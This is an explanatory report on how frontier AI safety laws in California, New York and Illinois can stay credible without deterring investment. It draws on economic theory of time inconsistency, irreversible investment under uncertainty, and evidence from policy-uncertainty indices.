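# Making frontier AI safety rules credible without deterring investment through policy volatility

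## What makes a safety rule credible and what makes policy volatile

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models to guard against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and to show a government or the public how they do so. California passed the first American state law of this kind in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. A company that decides today to build a data centre or recruit a team of safety testers will still be paying for it years from now, so it has to guess what the rules will require and how far it can rely on them to stay as announced. A government can choose the right requirements and still make it very hard for companies to rely on them.

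### Who the rules cover and what they require

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. According to Anderljung and Korinek's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the word "frontier" entered the debate through a July 2023 white paper they helped write. It meant highly capable models that could have capacities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten such companies in the United States and puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

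Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", and California's SB 53 uses computing power. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about that danger, and how it protects the model from theft. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office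 of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger.

Illinois goes further. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

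To build their products and comply with the rules, these companies make sunk investments, meaning spending they cannot recover if conditions change. Money spent on computing time for a training run is entirely sunk. Once the run ends, the company has only the model, which earns little if a regulator forbids its release. Data centres and chips are partly sunk. Their owner can rent out capacity or resell chips, but chips lose value as better ones appear, and the owner cannot move a building and its power connection to another country. Test facilities, such as the isolated networks on which a developer lets a model attempt cyberattacks, have few other uses. A company can stop paying a safety team's salaries, but it cannot recover the money it spent on recruitment or the months the team spent building tests.

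### Strictness is one thing, predictability another

Stringency is how much a rule requires of a firm. A rule can be stringent or unpredictable without being both, but the two are easy to confuse because companies complain about them together.

Aviation has a rule that is both strict and stable. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, a far stricter requirement than any American state imposes on AI developers. Anderljung and Korinek cite this requirement as a model for safety-critical technology. Manufacturers have known about it for decades, so they plan and budget for it.

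New York's RAISE Act is close to the opposite, a mild law with an unsettled history. It mainly requires disclosure, and its final version follows California's SB 53 on several key definitions. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and instead requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) recounts that the governor signed the New York law on December 19, 2025 with an agreement already in place to rewrite it. The text she signed covered companies based on their spending on computing. The agreed replacement used $500 million in revenue instead, lowered the penalties and added an oversight office. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the new office can write further rules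 of its own. Enforcement slipped to January 2027, as Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Before that date, members of both houses of Congress had drafted bills that would override state AI laws.

Policy volatility is frequent or abrupt change in rules or their enforcement, and the New York law has been volatile. Policy uncertainty is a firm's inability to predict what the rules will be or how a regulator will apply them. The two usually occur together, but not always. The March rewrite changed the law substantially but surprised few people, because the legislature had announced it three months earlier. The threat from Congress has not changed the statute so far, but it leaves developers unsure whether the statute will matter in two years. That uncertainty is probably worse for an investor than a change announced in advance.

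### Two ways for a rule to lose credibility

Credibility is the degree to which firms expect a rule to be kept and enforced as announced. It can fail in two directions.

If firms expect the government to drop a rule, they treat compliance as a temporary cost, do the minimum and put off anything expensive. American developers have had reason to think this way about state AI laws. In late 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. In June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws for three years. Temporary pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law for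 a limited time, makes planning awkward because a company cannot tell whether the state duties will return after three years.

Firms may also fear that the government will tighten the rule without warning. A company that meets every requirement when it starts a training run may find, once the model is ready, that it needs a permission nobody had mentioned. The restrictions on AI models in June 2026 gave firms grounds for this fear. A single bill can raise both fears. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The draft would replace developers' state obligations with a much heavier federal one. Elections also change what firms expect. After the November 2026 midterms, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI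 Policy* (Smith, 2026) argued that the result would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Repealing a safety rule and suddenly tightening it strand different assets. Repeal hurts companies that built test facilities and hired auditors to comply, while their data centres are worth as much as before or more. The expectation of repeal should therefore depress spending on safety in particular. Sudden tightening puts data centres and training runs at risk, so fear of it should depress spending on models, though a test facility may then prove to be the company's best investment. A government that hears only that "uncertainty is hurting investment" does not yet know whether companies expect repeal or fear tightening.

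Even a policymaker with a reputation for firmness may break a promise when circumstances are bad enough, so investors have to watch the circumstances as well as the person. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers*, by the economists Drazen and Masson, uses the example of a government that promises to hold its exchange rate but devalues if unemployment climbs too high. For the same reason, a very strict AI safety rule can be less credible than a moderate one. If enforcing it fully would halt a country's leading developer during a race with foreign rivals, companies may reasonably doubt that anyone will enforce it.

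### Why governments break promises they meant to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a competent, well-meaning government that stays in power will break promises. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises because a government has an incentive to abandon a promise once others have acted on it.

Kydland and Prescott's simplest illustration is a flood plain on which, all things considered, nobody should build. The government announces that it will not put up dams or levees there. But people understand that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the sensible and humane thing to do. So they build, and the government sends army engineers to put up levees. The government did what was best at each moment and ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. People's decisions today depend on what they expect the government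 to do later, but once those decisions are made, the government no longer has a reason to consider its influence on them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which sets out the case for their Nobel prize, stresses that this result requires neither a conflict of interest between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

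The same logic applies to regulation such as carbon taxes. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, consider a government that sets a high tax so that companies will invest in low-carbon technology. Once the companies have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices and please voters, without losing the plants already built. The companies expect this, so they do not invest.

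Governments face the same temptation with AI safety rules. Suppose a government promises years of strict audits so that developers will build serious testing operations. Once they have built them, it could relax the audits to help the industry grow, leaving early investors with costs that their slower rivals never paid. A government may also be tempted to become stricter. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that oil companies were holding back from new sources because they expected price controls later. Politicians who wanted to tax away "excessive" oil profits were right that the tax could not undo wells already drilled, but it could discourage new ones. Data centres are as exposed as oil wells to stricter policy after they are built.

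*Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) traces regulatory uncertainty to three sources: strategic interaction between government and firms (the time inconsistency just described), political volatility, and learning. Learning creates uncertainty because a government may discover that the damage it wants to prevent, or the cost of preventing it, differs from what it first believed. All three are present in AI, and learning is unusually fast, which makes the standard remedy harder to apply.

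### What a commitment device buys and what it costs

The standard remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it difficult or slow for a government to depart from its announced policy. Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker deviates, and procedures that make the rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested that Congress might legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. A company that can count on this delay has two years' notice of any change, so it gains less by postponing a sunk investment until it knows more. Economists call that gain the option value of waiting.

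A rule that binds a government also limits its freedom to respond to new evidence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concedes that a rule simple enough to do this may handle unforeseen events so badly that discretion would have worked better. Such an event might be an oil shock in monetary policy, where this debate began, or the next model in AI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on one hacking test rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a task in the top category. With capabilities changing this much within months, a two-year delay would leave a regulator applying rules that legislators wrote for much weaker systems.

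A rule can also become outdated because the technology changes direction. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that also relied on the computing power used in training. The governor vetoed it that September. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that shortly afterwards OpenAI released o1, a model whose abilities came partly from "thinking" for longer before it answered. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it would almost certainly have escaped the law. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, the governor had warned that any framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Anderljung and Korinek, who favour regulation, expect safety standards to change substantially and allow that AI may prove less risky than anticipated, in which case the burdens should shrink.

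A government that can change its rules at will can follow the evidence, but firms cannot plan around it. Committing to a rule lets firms plan, but the government may be stuck with the wrong rule when it matters. This trade-off can be eased. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can direct policymakers to respond differently to different circumstances, as long as the responses are settled beforehand. SB 53 has a modest provision in this spirit. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and the legislature decides whether to make the changes. Companies therefore know roughly when a revision might come and who would make it, though not what it would contain. Such arrangements cover only the changes someone anticipated, so a government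 still has to choose how much reliability to give up to deal with the rest.

### Does uncertainty do more harm than regulation?

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) argue in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, an April commentary from the Brookings Institution, that regulatory uncertainty discourages investment and innovation more consistently than regulation itself does. They use the term to mean a lack of clarity about what the rules are or how regulators will apply and enforce them.

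They base their case on a contrast between research on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and research on uncertainty. The GDPR studies have mixed results. One, covering 61 countries, found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets, with small technology firms hit harder and large IT providers showing no significant decline. Others found growing demand for privacy technology. Research on uncertainty, in their reading, consistently finds that companies delay, invest less and take out fewer patents. The most useful example comes from medical devices. Firms with the first device of a new kind spend about a third longer in the US approval process than those that follow, and the gap narrows when the regulator issues objective guidance. This clarity shortened the wait without any change to the requirement for approval.

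The argument has weaknesses. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn that innovation is hard to measure and that regulations rarely change in isolation, and both warnings apply to studies of uncertainty as much as to studies of the GDPR. The effects of regulation and uncertainty are also hard to separate. They suggest that European firms may have retreated to safer products partly because they were unsure how to comply. If so, some of the apparent effect of regulation was an effect of uncertainty. They conclude that uncertainty undermines innovation "or at minimum, delays" it. The difference matters to a government weighing a safety rule, because a data centre that opens a year late is a much smaller loss than one that never opens.

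The largest limitation of this research is that the firms it studies differ from frontier AI developers. The effect is clearest among smaller companies, while frontier developers are few, rich and in a hurry, and a developer that expects its rivals to keep going may not feel free to wait. The claim is therefore a hypothesis to test before anyone bases a rule on it. Researchers could test it against data on investment under policy uncertainty, China's crackdown on its internet platforms between 2020 and 2022, and what AI developers have done when rules changed.

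## How uncertainty about a rule makes a firm wait

By the textbook test, a firm should invest if the expected earnings exceed the cost, after marking down later earnings because money today is worth more than the same sum next year. Economists call the difference the net present value. The test assumes that the firm must decide now or never, but a company thinking of building a laboratory to test its AI models for dangerous abilities can usually build it next year instead, when it may know whether the law that makes the laboratory valuable is still in force.

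### Why waiting has a value

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) works out when a firm should use that choice. The firm in its model cannot undo a project once it commits, but it learns more about the project's prospects over time. Waiting costs the firm something, such as lost output or higher building costs. The firm should commit only if that cost exceeds the probability that the next period's news will make it regret the investment, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

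Only bad news enters this calculation. A firm that waits avoids an expense it could never recover if the news is bad, and if the news is good it can still build, having lost no more than the cost of the delay. A firm will therefore wait when the possible bad outcomes get worse, even if the good ones improve equally. Bernanke's result applies even to investors who like risk.

For waiting to make sense, a firm must also expect the uncertainty to clear up soon. Bernanke illustrates this with an economy that imports energy, just after its suppliers form a cartel that may or may not last. At first investors expect the cartel to collapse and keep buying machines that use a lot of energy. As it survives, they become unsure and for a while buy nothing, even though both energy-intensive and energy-saving machines would earn a positive return and their idle money earns none. Once the cartel looks permanent,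 they spend the money they held back on energy-saving machines all at once.

The standard treatment of the subject is a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) restated the book's argument as three conditions: future profits are uncertain, some of the spending is sunk, and the firm can choose when to invest. A firm in that position holds something like a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset. Investing uses up the option, so a project has to earn enough to cover the option's value as well as its own cost. Oil companies appear to behave this way. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg) found that Texas drillers responded to expected swings in the oil price about as much as the theory prescribes.

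### A test facility that repeal would make worthless

Suppose a developer can build a test facility for 100 units of money. The facility is worth 240 from the day it opens if the safety rule survives, and nothing if the legislature repeals the rule. The legislature will decide in a year, and the developer's discount rate is 10%, so it values 110 next year the same as 100 today.

If the rule has an even chance of surviving, building now is worth half of 240, minus the cost of 100, which comes to 20, so the project passes the textbook test. A developer that waits will build only if the rule survives, and will then gain 140. Since that gain would come a year later, waiting is worth 0.5 × 140 ÷ 1.1, or 63.6, more than three times the value of building now.

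If the facility were certain to be worth 120, the same as its average value under uncertainty, building now would still yield 20. Waiting would yield the same 20 a year later, which is worth 18.2 today, so the developer would build at once. It would also build at once if the two outcomes were equally likely but waiting would never reveal which one would occur, because its expected gain in today's terms would again be 20 from building now and 18.2 from waiting.

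With a survival probability *p*, the two choices are worth:

- Build now: 240*p* − 100
- Wait a year: *p* × 140 ÷ 1.1, or about 127.3*p*

Building now has a positive value if the survival probability *p* is above about 42%, where 240*p* exceeds 100. It is better than waiting only if *p* is above about 89%, where 240*p* − 100 exceeds 127.3*p*.

| Chance that the rule survives | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
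|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −4 | 50.9 | Wait |
| 50% | 20 | 63.6 | Wait |
| 75% | 80 | 95.5 | Wait |
| 90% | 116 | 114.5 | Build now |

Between 42% and 89%, the developer thinks the facility is worth having but still doesn't build it. If a government asked companies whether they support the rule, or whether they plan to invest under it, they could all say yes without any of them starting construction.

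Bernanke's comparison explains why the second threshold is so high. If the rule survives, a developer that waited loses 12.7, the difference between gaining 140 now and gaining it a year late. If the legislature repeals the rule, a developer that built loses 100. The expected losses are equal only when the rule is nearly eight times as likely to survive as to be repealed.

The same comparison shows that guaranteeing the facility some value after repeal is a far more practical way to persuade the developer to build now than raising its value if the rule survives. At even odds, the value if the rule survives would have to rise from 240 to 1,200 to make building now as good as waiting. Raising the value after repeal from zero to about 87 would have the same effect. A government could do this by agreeing to buy the facility, or by contracting for its tests whether or not the rule survives.

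### Doubt as a tax on investment

A rule's opponents may challenge it every year, with no date on which the question is settled. Dani Rodrik (1989) studied a problem of this kind in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, which looked at indebted countries in the 1980s where governments had reformed their economies but private investors had mostly stayed away. He compared moving capital into the activity a reform favours with leaving it where it is for good. His investor has no date to wait for and wants compensation for the risk of being stranded in that activity.

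When a reversal would be large enough to drive capital out again, the compensation investors need for that risk equals the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the combined cost of moving in and out. If those costs come to three-quarters of the capital, a 10% chance of reversal has the same effect as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return. At the same costs, even a reform that raises returns by ten percentage points, a very large improvement, leaves investors worse off than before if it brings a yearly risk of reversal above 13.3%. Rodrik concluded that governments might do better with a less ambitious reform that people expect to last.

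Doubt can also bring about the reversal that investors fear. Companies that have moved into an activity lobby to keep the policy that supports it, so a reform gains no defenders if distrust keeps companies out. In Rodrik's model, the same government intentions can lead to high investment and a reform that survives, or to low investment and a reform that is reversed. A law on AI audits could go either way for the same reason. Auditing firms and developers that had paid for test facilities before anyone proposed repeal would have something to lose from it.

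The tax Rodrik describes and the waiting Bernanke describes need different remedies. An early, final decision on the rule ends the waiting, whatever the decision is. It doesn't help a firm that expects another attempt at repeal next year. That firm will invest more only if it comes to think repeal is less likely.

### What certainty costs the government that provides it

Promising certainty has a downside, because the government must keep its promise even if circumstances change. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) asks how much certainty a government should offer when it wants firms to invest early but they would rather wait for information. Its model covers support for investment, such as subsidies or promised purchases.

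In their opening example, a firm can invest 6. It earns 1 in each period after investing, so it collects 2 if it invests immediately and 1 if it waits a period. It also receives whatever support the government has promised. Each unit of support costs the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and everyone will know which by the second period. The government announces in advance how much it will pay in each case, but it cannot make the amount depend on when the firm invested.

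1. A firm that invests at once spends 6 and earns 2, so it needs average support of at least 4.
2. The cheapest way to provide that average is to pay only when paying is cheap, with 8 in the cheap state and 0 in the costly one. The government's expected cost is 4.
3. This schedule fails, because the firm can do better by waiting. In the cheap state it invests late and gains 8 + 1 − 6 = 3, and in the costly state it stays out. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 on average, while investing at once is worth nothing.
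4. To stop the firm waiting, the government has to make the costly state less frightening. Any increase in support in the cheap state helps a firm that waited exactly as much as one that didn't, so it changes nothing. Support in the costly state reaches only a firm that has already invested. It has to rise to 3.
5. With 3 promised in the costly state, 5 in the cheap state is enough to keep the average at 4. Waiting is now worth nothing, and the firm invests at once.

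Moving the schedule from (8, 0) to (5, 3) leaves average support unchanged but raises the government's expected cost from 4 to 5.5, because the government now pays more when paying is expensive. It spends the extra 1.5 to get the firm to move early. The firm's expected profit is zero under both schedules.

In the fuller version of the model, firms sometimes profit from certainty. A vaccine maker keeps some of the benefit, because starting earlier raises its chance of having a vaccine to sell when the government buys. A wind farm developer is no better off if it receives the same future subsidy no matter when it builds. Safety testing probably resembles the vaccine case, since a team that starts early should have better tests by the time the law requires them.

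The numbers do not apply to a prohibition, because a ban on releasing an unsafe model isn't a payment, and a government may be happy for a developer to wait before training a model it might have to forbid. The reasoning about the bad state does apply to investment the government wants, such as test facilities. The government should protect early investors in such projects against the outcome they fear, and should expect to be less free to adapt as a result. For instance, a law repealing a rule could let companies use completed audits to satisfy whatever replaces it.

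Two assumptions limit where the result applies. Choi and colleagues assume the government can bind itself perfectly, which Kydland and Prescott thought governments find hard. They also assume it cannot reward firms for investing early, either because it cannot observe each firm's decision or because one policy has to cover every firm. With only five to ten frontier developers, a government might be able to reward early investment by reserving its support for those that built before a set date, which would bring back the cheaper schedule.

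### When uncertainty does not cause delay

The theory of waiting assumes that only one firm can take the opportunity. If a rival may take it first, the firm loses much more by waiting. In the test-facility example at even odds, building now becomes the better choice if opening a year late would cut the facility's value under a surviving rule from 240 to less than 144.

Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, modelled two firms that can each make an irreversible investment, where the first to invest has an advantage. Competition for the lead reduces the value of waiting and can remove it. The leader invests as soon as leading is no worse than following, rather than at the time that would suit it best, because otherwise its rival would invest first. More uncertainty can even bring the first investment forward, for example by making the follower wait, which gives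 the leader the market to itself for longer. But rivalry can also delay investment, because firms that expect any move to set off an expensive race may all prefer to wait.

An early investment may also give a firm an ability it can use in future markets. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* compares this option to grow with the option to defer. Uncertainty raises the value of both, so it could either encourage or delay investment.

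A firm also has less reason to wait if it can recover much of its investment. If the owner of the test facility could recover 80 after a repeal, the survival probability at which building beats waiting would fall from 89% to 61%. Dixit and Pindyck caution that firms often can't resell assets when they most need to. A steelmaker, for example, wants to sell its plant when the steel market is depressed and nobody else wants one. A developer that was the only one in trouble could probably sell its chips to a rival, but it would have far fewer buyers if a rule restricted every developer.

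Firms may also expect a new rule to exempt whatever already exists. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and is worth 120, and there is an even chance that a rule next year will make new data centres unprofitable while leaving old ones alone. Building now is worth 20. Waiting is worth 9.1, compared with 18.2 without the threat of the rule. This kind of uncertainty gives firms a reason to build sooner, so a government that hints at strict rules with generous exemptions may prompt the construction it hoped to limit.

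Earlier work by Walter Oi, Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel found that uncertainty could raise investment even without rivals or exemptions. Their firms can expand when prices are high and cut back when prices are low. If profit equals the square of the price, a steady price of 10 gives a profit of 100, while a price that is 5 half the time and 15 the other half gives 125 on average. The firm therefore wants more capital when prices fluctuate. Abel's *Optimal Investment Under Uncertainty* (1983) showed that Hartman's result still holds when firms know today's price and are unsure only about later ones. The result suits a company selling computing power in a volatile market, but it describes repeal poorly, because a repealed rule may never return and a test facility cannot double its output just because the rule survives.

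Research is a special case because a firm learns little by postponing it. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, observe that American spending on research and development falls much less in recessions than spending on buildings and equipment. They suggest that uncertainty encourages research, because doing the research is how a firm finds out what a project is worth. A developer has to train a larger model to learn what it can do, but a legislature will vote on a rule whether or not the developer has built anything. How a regulator will interpret a new rule is an intermediate case, since a company can find out by submitting its safety framework. Its rivals may then learn the answer without submitting their own, which gives each company a reason to let another go first.

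Even when uncertainty delays investment, it may either raise or lower a country's capital stock in the long run. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999), by Abel and Janice Eberly, points out that firms which cannot sell capital are slower to buy it but also keep it through bad times.

### Training runs, data centres and test facilities

The exceptions fit the race between frontier developers to build models. A lead of a few months can be worth a great deal, a model loses value quickly once a better one appears, and a developer can learn what a model can do only by training it. A developer unsure of next year's rules is therefore likely to train anyway, and may train sooner if it expects the rules to spare models already on sale. A credible threat to forbid a model's release is different, because a developer gains nothing from being first with a model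 that nobody may use.

Data centres are a mixed case, because only part of their cost is sunk and they take a long time to build. Keum (2020) notes an argument that short-lived uncertainty may matter little for projects that are slow to build and slow to pay off. A company that waits a year for a legislature to decide will also get its computing power a year late, and its competitors may have pulled ahead by then.

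Bernanke's theory best fits spending on test facilities and audit teams. Developers mostly cannot recover this money, a year's delay rarely loses them customers, and they will learn what the legislature decides whether or not they invest. They cannot lawfully wait once a duty is in force, so the delay affects spending beyond the legal minimum or ahead of a deadline. Preparation for Illinois's yearly audits is an obvious candidate for delay, because the proposed three-year suspension of state laws could still be in force when the audits start in 2028.

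How long developers wait to build testing facilities will depend on how much testing is worth to them without the law. A company might want to know whether its model can help someone build a weapon even if no statute requires it to check. If the facility in the example were worth 50 after repeal, the developer would need about an 80% chance that the law survives before building, down from 89%. That is still a high threshold for a state law that Congress has been drafting bills to override. The same political uncertainty could delay testing facilities without delaying the training runs that produce the models to be tested.

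## Measuring policy uncertainty and its effect on investment

To test whether firms delay investment when they are uncertain about a rule, economists need to measure that uncertainty. They cannot observe it directly, so most researchers count how often newspapers write about it. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced the best-known count, the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index. The index covers the whole American economy, so a government that wants to know how firms see its AI rules needs a much narrower measure. Narrower measures use the same method and share most of its problems.

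### How the EPU index works

Baker and colleagues calculate the index in five steps:

1. They search ten large American newspapers, from January 1985 onward, for articles that contain at least one word from each of three groups. The first group is "economic" or "economy", the second is "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and the third is "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House".
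2. They divide each paper's monthly count by the number of articles it printed that month.
3. They divide each paper's series by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually fluctuates, so that an erratic paper does not dominate.
4. They average the ten papers.
5. They rescale the result so that its mean from 1985 to 2009 is 100.

A reading of 200 means such articles are roughly twice as common as they were in those years. The index jumps around the Gulf Wars, close presidential elections and the 2011 fight over the federal debt ceiling, but political drama alone does not move it much. More than 8,000 articles covered the partial government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

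Baker and colleagues chose the policy words through an audit. Students at the University of Chicago used a 65-page manual to judge whether each of 12,009 articles discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The researchers then tried about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate terms and kept the set that made the fewest errors against the students' judgements. They dropped "tax" because it caught articles such as a bond-market report that mentioned tax-exempt securities. An index made from the students' judgements and one made by computer had a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data.

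That is a good result for such a crude method, but the students read only articles that already contained the economy and uncertainty words, about 0.5% of everything the papers printed. The audit therefore tested the policy words well, but it could not find articles about wavering policy that never used the word "uncertain". Political bias seems a smaller worry, since separate indices from the five most Republican and the five most Democratic papers had a correlation of 0.92. Outside the United States, the indices often draw on fewer newspapers. For China, where the state controls the media, Baker and colleagues relied on a single Hong Kong newspaper.

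The index covers too many policy areas to be a good measure of uncertainty about AI rules. Between 1985 and 2014, about 46% of the qualifying articles touched on taxes or government spending and about 17% on regulation of any kind, so a fierce dispute over AI audits could leave the index almost unchanged.

### Do exposed firms invest less?

The index has one value a month for the whole country, so the effect of uncertainty can't be separated from that of other events in the same month using the index alone. Baker and colleagues therefore used federal contract records to identify firms with more to lose from unpredictable policy. They calculated the share of each industry's revenue that came from the government, which ranged from 78% for makers of guided missiles to almost nothing in most industries. Then they compared how firms with high and low exposure behaved as the index moved, after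 controlling for each firm's usual level of investment and for anything that affected all firms at once.

The index rose by 135% from 2006 to 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the government, the estimates imply that a rise of this size cuts the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the typical firm's 4.2%, and yearly employment growth by 4.6 points. Sales show no statistically significant change. This fits the theory that uncertainty leads firms to delay investment, since a firm that postpones a new plant can keep running the old one.

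Government contracts are a poor measure of exposure to a safety rule. Finance is a closer comparison because financial firms sell the government very little but depend heavily on its regulators. These firms invested less when articles about uncertain financial regulation became more common. The estimated effect was statistically significant but small, about a sixth of the corresponding estimate for health care.

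Baker and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy using a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each variable depends on its own past and on the past of the others. In the model, a rise in the index of about 90 points, equal to the actual rise between 2005–06 and 2011–12, foreshadows a fall of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. The word "foreshadows" is theirs and does not imply causation. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to the model, the estimated fall in industrial production shrank by between a third and a half.

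Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, also found that firms invest less when a newspaper index of policy uncertainty is high. The link was significantly stronger for firms whose investments are harder to reverse, as Bernanke's theory predicts, and for firms that depend on government spending. A summary from the Society for Financial Studies puts the average investment delay at two years and the fall in corporate investment at up to a third during the financial crisis and its aftermath. The size of that fall is hard to interpret because the crisis would have cut investment severely even if every government had behaved predictably.

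A national index also doesn't identify which firms are worried. *Firm-Level Political Risk*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a measure drawn from the calls in which listed companies discuss their results with analysts. A program identifies two-word phrases typical of politics by comparing, for example, a political science textbook with an accounting textbook. It then counts how often those phrases occur together with words for risk or uncertainty and divides by the length of the call. Firms with higher scores invest and hire less, and their share prices fluctuate more. They also lobby more in the following quarter on the topic they discussed.

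The vast majority of the variation in these scores is between individual firms and is not explained by the national mood or the industry. This matters for AI because one developer may be in a dispute with a regulator while its rivals are not. But the measure covers only companies that hold such calls, and it records what managers choose to talk about. Managers lobbying against a rule have a reason to talk about it more.

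### Does a weak economy produce the uncertainty?

The causation could run the other way. Governments tend to leave policies alone in good times, but in a recession people expect them to act without knowing what they will do, and newspapers write more about both the economy and the government. Investment would then fall as the index rose, even if no firm cared about policy uncertainty.

Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, tested this possibility. They used the previous twelve months of wages, consumer prices, employment, industrial production, consumer sentiment and GDP to predict the EPU index, and accounted for 69.1% of its variation. They then split the index into the part these data predicted and the remainder, and tested which was associated with lower corporate investment.

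Only the predicted part of policy uncertainty was associated with lower investment. Its coefficients over the following four quarters ranged from −0.077 to −0.089, all statistically significant. The coefficients on the leftover part ranged from −0.003 to 0.013, close to zero and mostly positive, when they should have been negative if uncertainty deters investment. Yet the leftover part jumped at the September 11 attacks, the debt-ceiling dispute and presidential elections, which are the kinds of shock that should make firms delay investment.

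The 69.1% figure probably overstates how much of the index the economy explains. Six variables over twelve months give the model 72 values to fit the index with, and when Akey and colleagues used three composite factors instead, the share dropped to 35.8%. Consumer sentiment may also be partly a result of policy uncertainty, although their findings held when they left it out. They do not conclude that policy uncertainty is harmless. Some of the variation that moves with the economy may be real policy uncertainty, whose effects their method cannot separate from those of a recession.

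Their criticism applies most directly to studies that give every firm the same index value, as Gulen and Ion did. It applies less to Baker and colleagues' comparison between firms, because all the firms in it faced the same economy. A recession may still affect that comparison by changing what the government buys. Baker and colleagues tried to account for this by including actual and forecast government purchases, and the result held.

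### What the climate study adds

A better test needs changes in uncertainty that the economy did not cause. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in 146 events in American climate policy between 1985 and 2019, including 56 legislative actions, 40 regulatory actions and 6 court decisions. The events all had mainly political, ideological or climate-related causes.

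For each event, they counted climate-policy articles published that day and the next, then subtracted the count for the two days before to isolate the coverage the event added. They also recorded whether the event tightened policy, loosened it or did neither, and removed the part of the coverage explained by this direction. The remainder was meant to capture only uncertainty. An event could lower uncertainty as well as raise it. The measure fell in February 2016, when the Supreme Court halted the Clean Power Plan, a limit on power-station emissions, and gave firms a clearer idea of the near future.

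Gavriilidis and colleagues used this series as an instrument, so they studied only the movements in climate policy uncertainty that the events could explain. Economic and financial data did not help predict the series, so it seems to meet the objection about recessions. A 50% rise in uncertainty, about the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, reduced private investment by close to 2% after two years and output by 0.5%. Government investment did not respond significantly, which suggests that their estimates do not simply reflect changes in policy. Without the correction for direction, the estimated effects on industrial production and unemployment were noticeably weaker.

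This is the strongest evidence so far that policy uncertainty can reduce investment by itself. It is compatible with the criticism by Akey and colleagues, which was about the use of raw newspaper indices, and the method is in a way what they recommend. However, the result depends on the researchers' judgement about which events had political causes. The size of the effect should also not be applied to AI safety rules, because climate policy affects energy prices and therefore almost every firm, while the rules for frontier developers cover a handful of companies.

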